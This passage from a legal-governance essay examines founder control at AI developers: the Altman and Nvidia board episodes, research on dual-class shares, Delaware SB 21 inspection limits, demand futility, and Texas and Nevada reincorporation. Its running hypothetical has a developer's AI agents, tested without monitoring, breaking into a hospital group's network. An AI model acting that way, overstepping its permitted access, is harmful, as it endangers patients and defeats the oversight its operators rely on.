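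There was little doubt that OpenAI's board had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and he rejoined it the following March.

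The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive over AI safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of the company's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety can't oversee it, even if no particular product worries them.

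The directors also made mistakes that a better-prepared board could have avoided. They had not secured support from the staff or Microsoft, and they gave the public almost no explanation. So the episode does not prove that removing a popular founder is impossible, but directors who remember it will hesitate to try, and founders will know that their boards are reluctant.

### Nvidia in November 2026

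Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. It has one class of shares, and its founder, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4% of them. The argument over its board was about export controls and national security, so it has little direct bearing on model safety, but it is a recent and unusually public example of directors deciding whether they can do without a founder.

The day before Jensen Huang resigned, Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld argued in a Fortune article, *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (2026), that the directors had missed obvious red flags. In October 2025 the New York Times had reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips, was helping China evade American export controls. In May 2026 an investment firm betting against Nvidia's shares alleged "uncomfortably close ties"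 between Jensen Huang and Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang. The Times reported in late October that US intelligence believed Alice Huang was a Chinese asset. Nvidia had said that a review found no evidence of diverted chips, and Jensen Huang described the dealings with Megaspeed as normal.

Tian was right to ask who had carried out that review, whether it had gone to independent directors or only to managers, and whether the board had ever discussed Megaspeed. Export controls are binding law, so a breach would be the kind of legal risk that Delaware judges take most seriously. But Tian goes too far in suggesting that boards must catch even risks that nobody could have foreseen. Directors breach the oversight duty by acting in bad faith, and a newspaper's suspicions or a hostile investor's report do not show that they knew the company was breaking the law. They would probably have a good defence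 if they had asked about the reports and honestly believed the review, but a shareholder's case would be stronger if they never asked.

Huang stepped down on November 12, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). A few days later the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said publicly that the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him (Barua, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*). But on November 23 they voted unanimously to reinstate him.

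Nvidia announced that its directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour, and that after hearing from senior US officials they were confident he posed no security risk. The directors decided they could trust Huang before the board's own investigation, run by independent directors with independent lawyers, had finished. One reason may have been how much investors wanted him. A Financial Times headline listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog credited his return with adding $1 trillion to Nvidia's value.

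A board can defend such a decision, because keeping the founder may be the right business judgment if losing him would cost shareholders a fortune. Nvidia's directors also took some precautions. Jones stayed on as chair, so Huang did not get control of the agenda. A new committee of independent directors will oversee export controls and national security, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee. These measures resemble what Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes, and they would help the directors in a later oversight suit. But the criticism continued, and CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the reinstatement had led to closer scrutiny by Congress.

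The investigation's conclusions will be a harder test for the board. If they are bad for Huang, the directors will have to consider removing someone they have already found they could not do without for two weeks. A founder with 64% of the votes could replace directors who considered such a removal. Huang can't, so Nvidia's board could still remove him, though doing so would hurt the company.

### The case for founder control

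Protection from shareholder pressure lets a founder ignore warnings, but it could also let a founder act on them. Teague wanted to go without safety monitoring to save $90 million in sales, but another founder might have accepted the loss. At a company with scattered shareholders, directors who gave up $90 million might face an activist fund demanding their seats. A founder with most of the votes can accept the delay even if the fund objects.

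Companies argue that unequal voting rights help them pursue long-term goals. Alphabet's board, for example, credits its share structure with long-term stability and the flexibility to lead in a competitive industry. Even the Council of Institutional Investors concedes in its letter that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value". SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and almost as much in the first three months of 2026, and it warned investors that it might choose long-term projects over others with more short-term upside. This is good evidence that founder control lets a company lose money for a distant goal. But SpaceX attributes the losses in its AI business largely to the cost of developing models and building computing capacity, so they do not show that a founder will spend money on safety.

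Founder control lets a cautious founder resist impatient investors, but it also lets a reckless founder resist worried ones. The defence of founder control therefore depends on founders being more cautious than their shareholders, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

One reason is the gap between what founders own and what they control. Suppose Teague estimates that releasing a model early would cost Wrenmoor $100 million on average, allowing for the chance of a disaster. With a 15% stake, she would bear only $15 million of this. If the fame of being first is worth $20 million to her, she gains by releasing the model, even though the company loses. If she owned all of Wrenmoor, she would bear the full $100 million and would wait. Her partial stake distorts her decision when she wants something that she does not have to share, such as fame, power or victory over a rival. If she cared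 only about money, it would not, because she would bear 15% of the losses and receive 15% of the gains.

The other reason is that outside investors may care more about safety than the argument assumes. Large funds own shares in hospitals, banks and thousands of other companies that an AI disaster could damage. James McRitchie failed to persuade Laster that Meta's directors must consider such losses, but the funds can still consider them when they vote. Engine No. 1 won its seats at ExxonMobil partly by arguing that the company was ignoring the long-term risks of climate change. But fund managers also compete on quarterly returns, and few have had to choose between safety and a large loss at an AI developer.

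### What the research has found

Most research on founder control measures investors' returns or company value, and the results are mixed. Ritter's figures are the most favourable to founder control. According to Lichtenberg, Ritter looked at the first three years after American technology companies went public, going back to 1980. Companies with more than one share class returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, and those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. This comparison of averages can't show that unequal votes caused the difference. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control because investors compete to buy in.

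The advantage may not last. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, first circulated in 2018, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared the valuations of US companies with unequal votes and similar companies without them over time. They found that companies with unequal votes were worth more at first, but that this premium disappeared within six to nine years. This supports the Council's seven-year limit better than it supports a ban.

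*Extreme Governance*, a 2010 study by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, separated the effects of ownership and control. They compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and compared their market value with the value of their assets. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when insiders had more of the votes. They also tried to isolate cause and effect by using facts that predicted whether a company would adopt unequal votes, such as whether it bore its founder's name. The resulting estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

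*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, a 2009 paper by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their equity widened, chief executives were paid more and companies more often made acquisitions that destroyed shareholder value. Teague's gap is 49 percentage points. These results are consistent with the concern that founders with small stakes use control for their own purposes, but overpaying for an acquisition is a different failure from ignoring a dangerous test result.

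Founders look better in studies of who runs a company. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in 2009 that founders were chief executives at 11% of the largest American public companies. Their firms spent more on research and equipment than others did. An investor who held equal amounts of stock in each of these firms from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the market benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after adjusting for other differences between the companies. Some of this probably reflects survival, since boards replace many founders who do badly. Some founders, such as Huang, also run companies they don't control.

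Evidence on accidents is scarcer, and it gives defenders of founder control some indirect support. In a 2017 study, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. Workloads also rose and some spending fell at these companies, which suggests that managers were cutting corners to meet the forecasts. In 2021 Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw reported that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought public companies. Stock market pressure can apparently make workplaces more dangerous, and an owner free of it may do better. But private equity firms own most of the equity in the companies they control, whereas Teague owns 15%, and neither study compared founder-controlled companies with others.

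None of these studies measures AI safety. Share prices are a poor substitute because they leave out most of the harm to people outside the company. Workplace injuries differ from AI accidents because an injured worker is on the company's premises and usually covered by its insurance, while a model's failure could harm people anywhere. A direct test would compare how often founder-controlled developers and others break their safety frameworks or have serious incidents. The reports required by California's SB 53 may eventually provide some of the data. But with only about a dozen large developers to compare, it would be hard to separate the effect of founder control from the effect of a few founders' personalities.

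## Getting the records and the right to sue

Suppose that in May 2027 Wrenmoor's agents break into the hospital group's network, and a pension fund that owns Wrenmoor shares wants to sue the directors. The fund can't outvote Teague, but it can go to the Court of Chancery if it has specific facts about what each director knew or stood to lose. It has to find those facts itself, because a shareholder can't demand evidence from the other side until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A June 2025 ruling in litigation against Boeing's directors confirmed this bar on early discovery.

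The fund's main source is therefore a books-and-records request, a shareholder's legal request to inspect company documents.

### What a shareholder can inspect

The fund first sends Wrenmoor a sworn written demand for the records. The fund must give a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and describe with reasonable precision the documents it wants. If Wrenmoor refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, the fund can ask the court to order an inspection.

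To investigate wrongdoing, a shareholder needs a credible basis for suspecting it, and press coverage can provide one. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order against the media company Paramount, whose controlling shareholder had, according to news reports, blocked a sale of the company and used buyers' interest to sell her own stake first. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that shareholders may rely on hearsay if it is reliable enough. Rosenello and Brown, lawyers at Skadden, add that judges may consider evidence that emerged after the request only in exceptional circumstances, and that the justices split three to two. A report that Wrenmoor had left its tests unmonitored would probably give the Wrenmoor fund a credible basis, but news that hospitals had turned patients away might not.

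Until 2025, Delaware's statute did not define "books and records", and courts let shareholders read emails if formal board documents were not enough, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025). Even then, informal materials were the exception, according to the law firm Morris James (2026) in its discussion of a ruling about the advertising company The Trade Desk.

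In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporate law through SB 21 (Delaware State Senate, *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21*, 2025). The amended law lists nine kinds of document, and a court can't normally order a company to produce anything else. Most are routine, such as bylaws and annual accounts. The fund would mainly want board and committee minutes, papers that went to the directors, and the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose their ties.

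| What the fund wants | Can it get this? |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and its safety committee | Yes, and the statute sets no age limit |
| The April report, which warned that agents had tried to enter the hospital group's network | Yes, if the board took some action in connection with it; otherwise Wrenmoor can object |
| The directors' independence questionnaires | Yes |
| An email in which Teague tells engineers to leave the monitoring off | Only if the fund shows a "compelling need" and meets a high standard of proof |
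| Engineers' messages about the failed March repair | Same as for the email |

The April report may be hard to get because the statute covers papers that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. If the directors read the report and did nothing, Wrenmoor could argue that it wasn't connected with any action. The fund would answer that letting the tests continue was itself a decision. A judge may well be reluctant to let a board keep a warning secret by ignoring it, but the wording gives companies this argument whenever shareholders complain that the board failed to act.

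For emails and other records not on the list, the fund must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is "necessary and essential" to its purpose. Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not, and the fund would have to meet it without having read the record.

One shareholder has already met this test, but the company never sent a lawyer to oppose his request, so the magistrate had to accept his factual allegations as true. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025), a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, granted nearly everything requested by the former chief executive of a small events company, who said its chairman had hidden its finances from him while he was running it. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that another magistrate, ruling after a trial, defined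 both "compelling need" and the standard of proof. That shareholder wanted to value his stake, so the ruling may not help much with a request about who knew of a safety failure.

A company that keeps no minutes can lose some of this protection, because the court may then order it to produce their functional equivalent, which could include emails. The exception does not cover missing board papers. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025), companies with thorough and consistent board records can take advantage of the new limits, although the requests remain a viable tool for shareholders. Wrenmoor therefore has another reason to keep good minutes for its safety committee, since they make it less likely that a shareholder will see Teague's emails. The drawback for the fund is that company lawyers usually edit minutes,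 which may make them less candid than an engineer's messages.

Records can also help defeat the claims of the shareholder who obtained them. Boeing's shareholders inspected its board papers before suing over the door plug, and cited many of them in their complaint. Boeing's lawyers then filed well over a hundred exhibits of their own. Zurn read the documents to check whether the complaint described them accurately, and concluded that the shareholders' own account described a board "attentive to safety". SB 21 lets a company insist on such a check by requiring the shareholder to agree, before receiving documents, that everything in them counts as part of any later complaint.

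A director can see much more of a company's records than a shareholder can. Under SB 21, a Wrenmoor director may inspect the company's "other corporate records" as well as the nine listed kinds, for any purpose reasonably related to her position. To stop her, the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. A director who suspected in April that Teague was hiding something could ask for the emails that the fund would struggle to get in June.

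### What else SB 21 changed

Delaware passed SB 21 while several founder-led companies were leaving for Texas or Nevada. Much of the law protects founders and other large shareholders in their dealings with the companies they control.

The bill made its three-part definition of a controlling shareholder the only one that applies. In 2024 a Delaware judge had treated Elon Musk as Tesla's controller for the purposes of his pay, although he held only about 22% of the votes. Someone with less than a third of the votes now counts as a controlling shareholder only if they have the right to choose most of the board.

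Under a safe harbour for controllers who do business with the company, courts can't award damages or cancel the deal for breach of duty if it gets the required approvals. Most deals need approval from either a committee of at least two disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A deal that takes the company private needs both. Without these approvals, the controller has to show that the deal was fair. An order to leave safety tests unmonitored isn't a deal with the company, so the safe harbour wouldn't cover it. The bill also protects careless controllers, but that wouldn't help Teague if she knew she was breaking the law.

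SB 21 also created a presumption that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's tests of independence from the company and, where relevant, from the controller. To overcome it, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest or relationship. Legislators wrote this rule for judging "an act or transaction", mainly a company's deals with insiders. It is unclear whether courts will also use it to decide if directors can be trusted to consider a suit over poor oversight.

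Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the bill almost immediately. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that he was suing over Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025) records that the purchase was approved without a shareholder vote by a committee of directors whom the board considered independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. Rutledge argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power to do justice between the parties and had eliminated existing claims.

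The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Rutledge in February 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear these claims and that the legislature had only changed the standard for granting relief. Shareholders had no vested right to the previous standard for older claims. Rutledge had not challenged the limits on inspecting records, and Wright noted that those limits would probably have survived even if he had won.

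### Whether the board could judge the claim

If the fund asks Wrenmoor's board to sue, it concedes that the board is fit to decide, and courts usually respect a refusal. Shareholders therefore nearly always sue without asking and try to show demand futility, meaning that the board could not have considered the request impartially.

The leading case involved Facebook. In 2016 its board approved a new share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock while keeping control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it also paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then sued Zuckerberg and other directors to recover that money for the company, without first asking the board to sue.

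The Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) dismissed the suit and adopted a test that Laster had devised in the lower court. A judge asks three questions about each director on the board when the suit begins:

1. Did the director gain a material personal benefit from the alleged wrongdoing?
2. Is the director substantially likely to be liable for it?
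3. Does the director lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or is substantially likely to be liable?

A "yes" to any of these questions disqualifies a director, and the shareholder may sue if at least half the board is disqualified. On a nine-member board, at least five directors must be disqualified.

Carelessness doesn't count under the second question if the company's charter has an exculpation clause, because the clause protects directors from owing damages for it. In an oversight case, the fund must therefore plead specific facts suggesting bad faith before it can question any witnesses. Shareholders in the door-plug case needed to disqualify six of Boeing's twelve directors, and they failed because Zurn found no bad faith.

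If all nine Wrenmoor directors read the April report and knowingly let the unmonitored tests continue, the fund has a good argument on the second question for every one of them, and their ties to Teague hardly matter. If Teague hid the report from the outside directors, those ties become crucial, because those directors would be unlikely to face liability and the fund would have to show that they couldn't fairly decide whether to sue her.

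### Which ties to a founder count

Facebook's board had nine members. The company didn't argue that Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg or Marc Andreessen could be impartial, and the pension fund conceded that two others could, so it needed two of the remaining four. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected its case against three of them:

- **Reed Hastings**, the co-founder of Netflix, ran a company that bought advertising from Facebook. The pension fund did not show that the purchases mattered much to Netflix or that it got special terms. Hastings also favoured founder control, but the court said he might honestly think it good for a company's value.
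- **Peter Thiel** was an early investor and, the pension fund said, Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor. The seat supposedly brought deals to Thiel's investment firm, but the pension fund could not name one. Zuckerberg had kept Thiel on the board through two public scandals. The court thought this irrelevant unless the seat was important to Thiel, and he was rich and prominent without it.
- **Erskine Bowles** had received an exemption from the board's retirement age, and banks with links to him had earned fees from the abandoned plan. Nothing suggested that he had profited personally or owed Zuckerberg anything in return.

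The general test is whether a director is too "beholden" to the founder to decide on the merits. Delaware courts have taken the view since at least 1984 that nomination by the founder alone does not show this. SB 21 now provides that an interested person's nomination of a director, or vote for one, is not "of itself" evidence against that director's impartiality. If a founder's nomination or vote were enough to disqualify a director, nobody on Wrenmoor's board could count as impartial, and any shareholder could take over the company's legal claims after any misfortune.

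That is a fair reason not to treat nomination as decisive, but it doesn't show that nomination is harmless. Teague can remove a director as easily as she appointed him. Savitt, McLeod and Reddy (2020), in *Delaware Reaffirms Director Independence Principle in Founder-Led Company*, described the lower court's ruling in the Facebook case as a notable application of the presumption that directors are independent. They had represented most of the directors. The test is also better at detecting financial dependence than admiration. A director who needs nothing from a founder but thinks she is a genius may be no more willing to sue her than one who depends on her for a salary.

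Courts have found stronger ties in other cases. Mark Pincus controlled Zynga, the online game maker he founded, when shareholders sued over share sales by insiders. In 2016 the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who, with her husband, owned a private plane with Pincus, which suggests a close relationship. The court also doubted the independence of two investors on the board, whom the board itself had not classed as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

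The Blue Bell suit also depended partly on a single director. The lower court had found the shareholder one director short, but Strine disagreed about W.J. Rankin, a retired executive who had spent his career at the company and owed his rise to the Kruse family. The family had also helped raise money for a college building named after him. Rankin no longer needed the job, but Strine thought it reasonable to doubt that he could vote to sue people he owed so much.

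Directors' behaviour can also count against them. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The judge found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove a special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. That case concerned voting control, and the ruling came before a full trial, but minutes showing that Wrenmoor's outside directors dropped every objection as soon as Teague showed disapproval would similarly help the fund argue that they had acted to appease Teague.

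### Counting Wrenmoor's directors

Suppose Teague hid the April report from the seven outside directors, one of whom has since become Wrenmoor's president and reports to her. The fund sues without first asking the board.

| Director | Could this director fairly decide whether to sue Teague? | Disqualified so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nora Teague | No. She would be deciding whether to sue herself. | 1 |
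| Head of research | No. Teague controls his job and pay. | 2 |
| President | No, for the same reason. | 3 |
| Business partner | No. Most of his fortune is in a chip company that he and Teague own together. | 4 |
| Early investor and friend | Probably yes. He is in much the same position as Thiel. | 4 |
| Head of a software company that buys access to Wrenmoor's models | Probably yes, unless the contract is vital to her company. | 4 |
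| Professor of computer science | Yes, on the facts known so far. | 4 |
| Former airline safety chief | Yes. | 4 |
| Retired judge | Yes. | 4 |

Four is one fewer than the plaintiff needs, so the judge would dismiss the suit even if the claim against Teague were strong. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted this consequence in the Facebook case, pointing out that impartial directors might decide that even a claim likely to succeed wasn't worth the company's time and money.

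Suppose the professor discloses in her questionnaire that Teague personally funds three-quarters of her laboratory's budget and decides every year whether to continue. If the professor votes to sue, she could lose her laboratory and have to dismiss her staff. A judge could reasonably doubt her impartiality, which would bring the count to five and let the fund go ahead. A single small gift from Teague to the university probably wouldn't be enough to raise that doubt.

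SB 21 could make this argument harder if Wrenmoor is listed. Stock-exchange independence tests mainly cover payments to directors, their families and organisations they run, so a grant to the professor's laboratory might not disqualify her. If the board had found her independent and the court applied the new presumption, the fund would have to explain in detail why the money mattered to her.

A director's knowledge could also supply the fifth vote. If the retired judge had privately read the April report and agreed to keep it from the others, he would probably face liability, which would disqualify him under the second question. But the evidence might be in an email, which is harder to obtain than a questionnaire.

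The count also depends on when the fund sues. If one of the five impartial directors resigned and nobody replaced her, the board would have eight members and four would be enough. But in the months the fund spends getting records, Teague could replace her business partner with a stranger who knew nothing about the tests, and the count would fall to three. Directors of a company with scattered shareholders can also change who sits on the board, but Teague can do it without anyone else's vote.

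Showing that five directors cannot impartially consider a demand to sue does not guarantee a trial. The board can still appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim, and the committee may ask the court to dismiss it. The court will examine the committee's independence and reasons more closely than it would an ordinary business decision.

### Suits pending in 2026

Shareholders have brought derivative suits against several technology and health companies. Of the best-known suits pending in 2026, two concern the material that companies used to train AI, and none alleges that an AI model behaved dangerously.

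Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 people, including Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, in a California federal court on November 11, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports his allegation that Google trained its models on several pirated datasets and extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech. He says the board ignored red flags while the company faced a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the suit connects these risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks. If all ten of Alphabet's 2026 nominees are on its board, Rosen needs to disqualify five of them, and Page, Brin and Pichai would account for only three.

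Apple's directors and executives face a similar suit, filed in August in a California federal court. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports that they are accused of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI services. Apple is incorporated in California, so Delaware's rules on directors don't govern the case directly.

Both suits resemble *Massey*, because the shareholders accuse directors of choosing to break the law for profit. Copyright is binding law, so the shareholders can more easily answer the objection that they are complaining about a business risk. But judges are still working out which uses of copyrighted material are lawful. In 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could train its models on books but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Shareholders would struggle to accuse directors of bad faith if they had relied on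 honest legal advice in such an unsettled area, although the allegations about pirated data are harder for those directors to answer. A ruling on copyright would do little to clarify a board's duty to prevent dangerous behaviour by a model.

A separate suit alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored years of privacy violations, including the unlawful tracking of children. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes the suit and cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general.

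The UnitedHealth case is closer to safety. In an amended complaint of August 7, 2026, shareholders allege that directors of the health insurer ignored weak cybersecurity at a business it had bought, which later suffered the largest healthcare data breach on record in the US. They also allege that the company shut down an internal audit programme after it found problems in Medicare billing. Tozzi and Voreacos (2026), in *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*, report that the complaint draws on former insiders, who can give shareholders information that board papers would not contain. On cybersecurity, the shareholders must still deal with *SolarWinds*, in which weak defences alone were not enough.

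The clearest case about safety involves Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. Shareholders accuse its directors and executives of failing to protect children on the platform and of trading on inside information. Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit* reports that in September 2026 the directors asked Delaware's chancellor to dismiss the suit, arguing that the board had consistently monitored safety risks. No ruling had been reported by early December. The alleged danger comes from other users, much like the danger from criminals who misuse an AI model. If the court lets the suit proceed, shareholders of AI developers will have a better answer to Glasscock's doubt that directors can be liable for what outsiders do.

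## How a company's home state and charter can limit suits

The pension fund's rights to read Wrenmoor's records and sue its directors come from Delaware law, but Wrenmoor does not have to remain a Delaware company. Directors' duties are generally governed by the law of the state of incorporation, regardless of where the company has its offices or where the shareholder sues. Wrenmoor could therefore come under Texas law by reincorporating there, without moving any employees.

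### How a founder can change the rules

Under Delaware's statute, the board proposes a move and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. At Wrenmoor, Teague controls both steps.

A shareholder can challenge a company's decision to reincorporate in another state, but Delaware judges usually defer to that decision if the company isn't trying to escape a particular claim. In February 2025, in *Maffei v. Palkon*, the Delaware Supreme Court considered a plan to reincorporate the travel company Tripadvisor in Nevada. Its controlling shareholder, Gregory Maffei, backed the plan, but few outside shareholders did. The court held that possible protection from future suits was too speculative a benefit to justify reviewing the move's fairness, since nobody had pointed to an existing or threatened claim.

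A founder who wants more favorable law should therefore move the company before anything goes wrong. If Teague proposed a move in June 2027, a few weeks after the hospital attack, the pension fund could argue that she was trying to avoid its claim.

### Texas after SB 29

Texas rewrote much of its corporate law in May 2025 through SB 29, an act *relating to the formation, governance, and internal management of domestic entities*. At every listed Texas company, and at others that opt in, the law now presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith, on adequate information, in the company's interests and within the law. A shareholder who sues must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

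For oversight claims, this standard is closer to Delaware's than it looks. Delaware shareholders already have to prove bad faith, and directors who knowingly let a company skip a legally required test could be liable in either state. The outcome in Texas is unclear when a board knows it has no reporting system for model safety and does nothing about it. Delaware treats that as bad faith, but a Texas judge would have to decide whether it is also "intentional misconduct", which SB 29 does not define. The act also provides that directors do not breach a Texas duty merely by declining to follow other states' judicial decisions, so Texas boards need not follow *Caremark*.

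The two states differ much more on who can sue and which company records they can read before suing. A listed Texas company may set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit, and shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it. At a company worth $1 billion, a 3% stake costs $30 million, and a large pension fund might well own that much. At a company worth $1 trillion, it costs $30 billion, more than the total investments of many public pension funds.

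Texas also requires a shareholder to make a written demand on the board before suing, even if the shareholder can prove that a demand would be futile. The company can then ask a court to find that the directors reviewing the claim are independent. The court must normally hold a hearing within 45 days, and its finding stands unless new facts prove otherwise.

SB 29 makes that demand harder to prepare by excluding emails and text messages from the records shareholders can inspect, unless a message itself carries out a corporate action. A listed company can also reject a request that it reasonably links to a derivative suit the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring, whereas in Delaware investigating a possible suit is one of the main reasons for requesting records. The shareholder can still ask a court to order an inspection, and can seek evidence once a suit is under way.

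SB 29 also lets companies waive jury trials in their bylaws, and it treats anyone who keeps holding listed shares as having agreed to the waiver. Shareholders lose little compared with Delaware, where the Court of Chancery has no juries.

The first court test of the 3% threshold involved Southwest Airlines. Vladimir Gusinsky owned 100 of its roughly 491 million shares and would have needed about 14.7 million, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). He had complained to the board in April 2025, before SB 29 became law. Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas’s Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed his suit in March 2026 and barred him from bringing it again. Dunshee notes in *Derivative Suits* (2026) that the company could enforce a threshold it had adopted after receiving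 his complaint. The claim belonged to Southwest, so Gusinsky had no vested right to pursue it.

That ruling came from one federal trial judge and does not bind Texas state courts. If those courts follow it, a Texas company could wait until a shareholder complains about a safety failure and then adopt a threshold that the shareholder can't meet.

### How Nevada differs

Nevada protects directors and officers by statute, even if the charter has no clause protecting them. To win damages, a shareholder must rebut a presumption of good faith and prove a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that gross negligence is never enough, and that the shareholder must show the director knew the conduct was wrongful.

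Nevada law differs most from Delaware law when directors have a conflict of interest. A Delaware director who sells property to the company at an unfair price can owe damages even if he thought the price was fair, whereas a Nevada director generally must have known he was doing wrong. The gap is narrower for oversight claims because both states require knowledge. In Nevada, as in Texas, the shareholder would have to argue that consciously neglecting a duty counts as intentional misconduct.

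| | Delaware | Texas, listed company | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof needed for damages over poor oversight | Bad faith, including conscious neglect of a known duty | Fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers | Fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law |
| Minimum stake for a derivative suit | None | Up to 3%, if the company's charter or bylaws require it | None |
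| Must the shareholder ask the board first? | Not if asking would be futile | Always | Not if asking would be futile |
| Board minutes before suing | Yes, for a proper purpose | The company can refuse if it expects a derivative suit | Little or no right to them at a listed company |

### The suits over Tesla and xAI

On April 17, 2024, Tesla announced that it would ask shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas, along with a bylaw confining derivative suits to Texas courts. Shareholders filed three suits in Delaware over the next two months, the last on June 13. Later that day, holders of 63% of the shares voted to approve the move.

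All three suits included oversight claims. In the last one, shareholders alleged that Elon Musk had founded the AI developer xAI in competition with Tesla, hired Tesla's staff for it, diverted microchips to it and used Tesla's data, while the directors failed to supervise him. They called the idea that a chief executive could do this with his board's evident approval "preposterous", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). Rhode Island's public pension fund made similar allegations and also alleged that the board had no reliable system for checking whether Musk followed the company's ethics code. The remaining suit accused Musk of insider trading and the directors of having inadequate controls against it.

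The cases first went to Chancellor McCormick, who had twice rejected Musk's pay package. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reports that she drew Scrabble tiles from a bag to reassign the cases after lawyers for Musk and Tesla accused her of bias. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three on April 13, 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

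The shareholders argued that David should apply the bylaw in force when they sued, which required them to sue in Delaware. She answered that anyone who buys stock accepts that the bylaws may change, so a shareholder never acquires a vested right to a particular court, even by filing a complaint there. The timing also helped Tesla, which had announced the Texas bylaw before anyone sued. The bylaw then took effect before the defendants appeared in court. Tesla's side conceded that the answer might be different if both sides had already put time and money into a case.

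Under Delaware's statute, a company's move to another state does not change the law governing earlier events, and Tesla accepted that Delaware law still applied to these claims. David held that this settles which law a judge must use, but not which court hears the case. She also refused to consider whether Texas's rules were worse for shareholders, writing that "the owners of the corporation voted" to send derivative suits there.

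That argument is more convincing at Tesla, where Musk did not have enough votes to approve the move alone, than it would be at Wrenmoor, where Teague could approve a move without the other owners.

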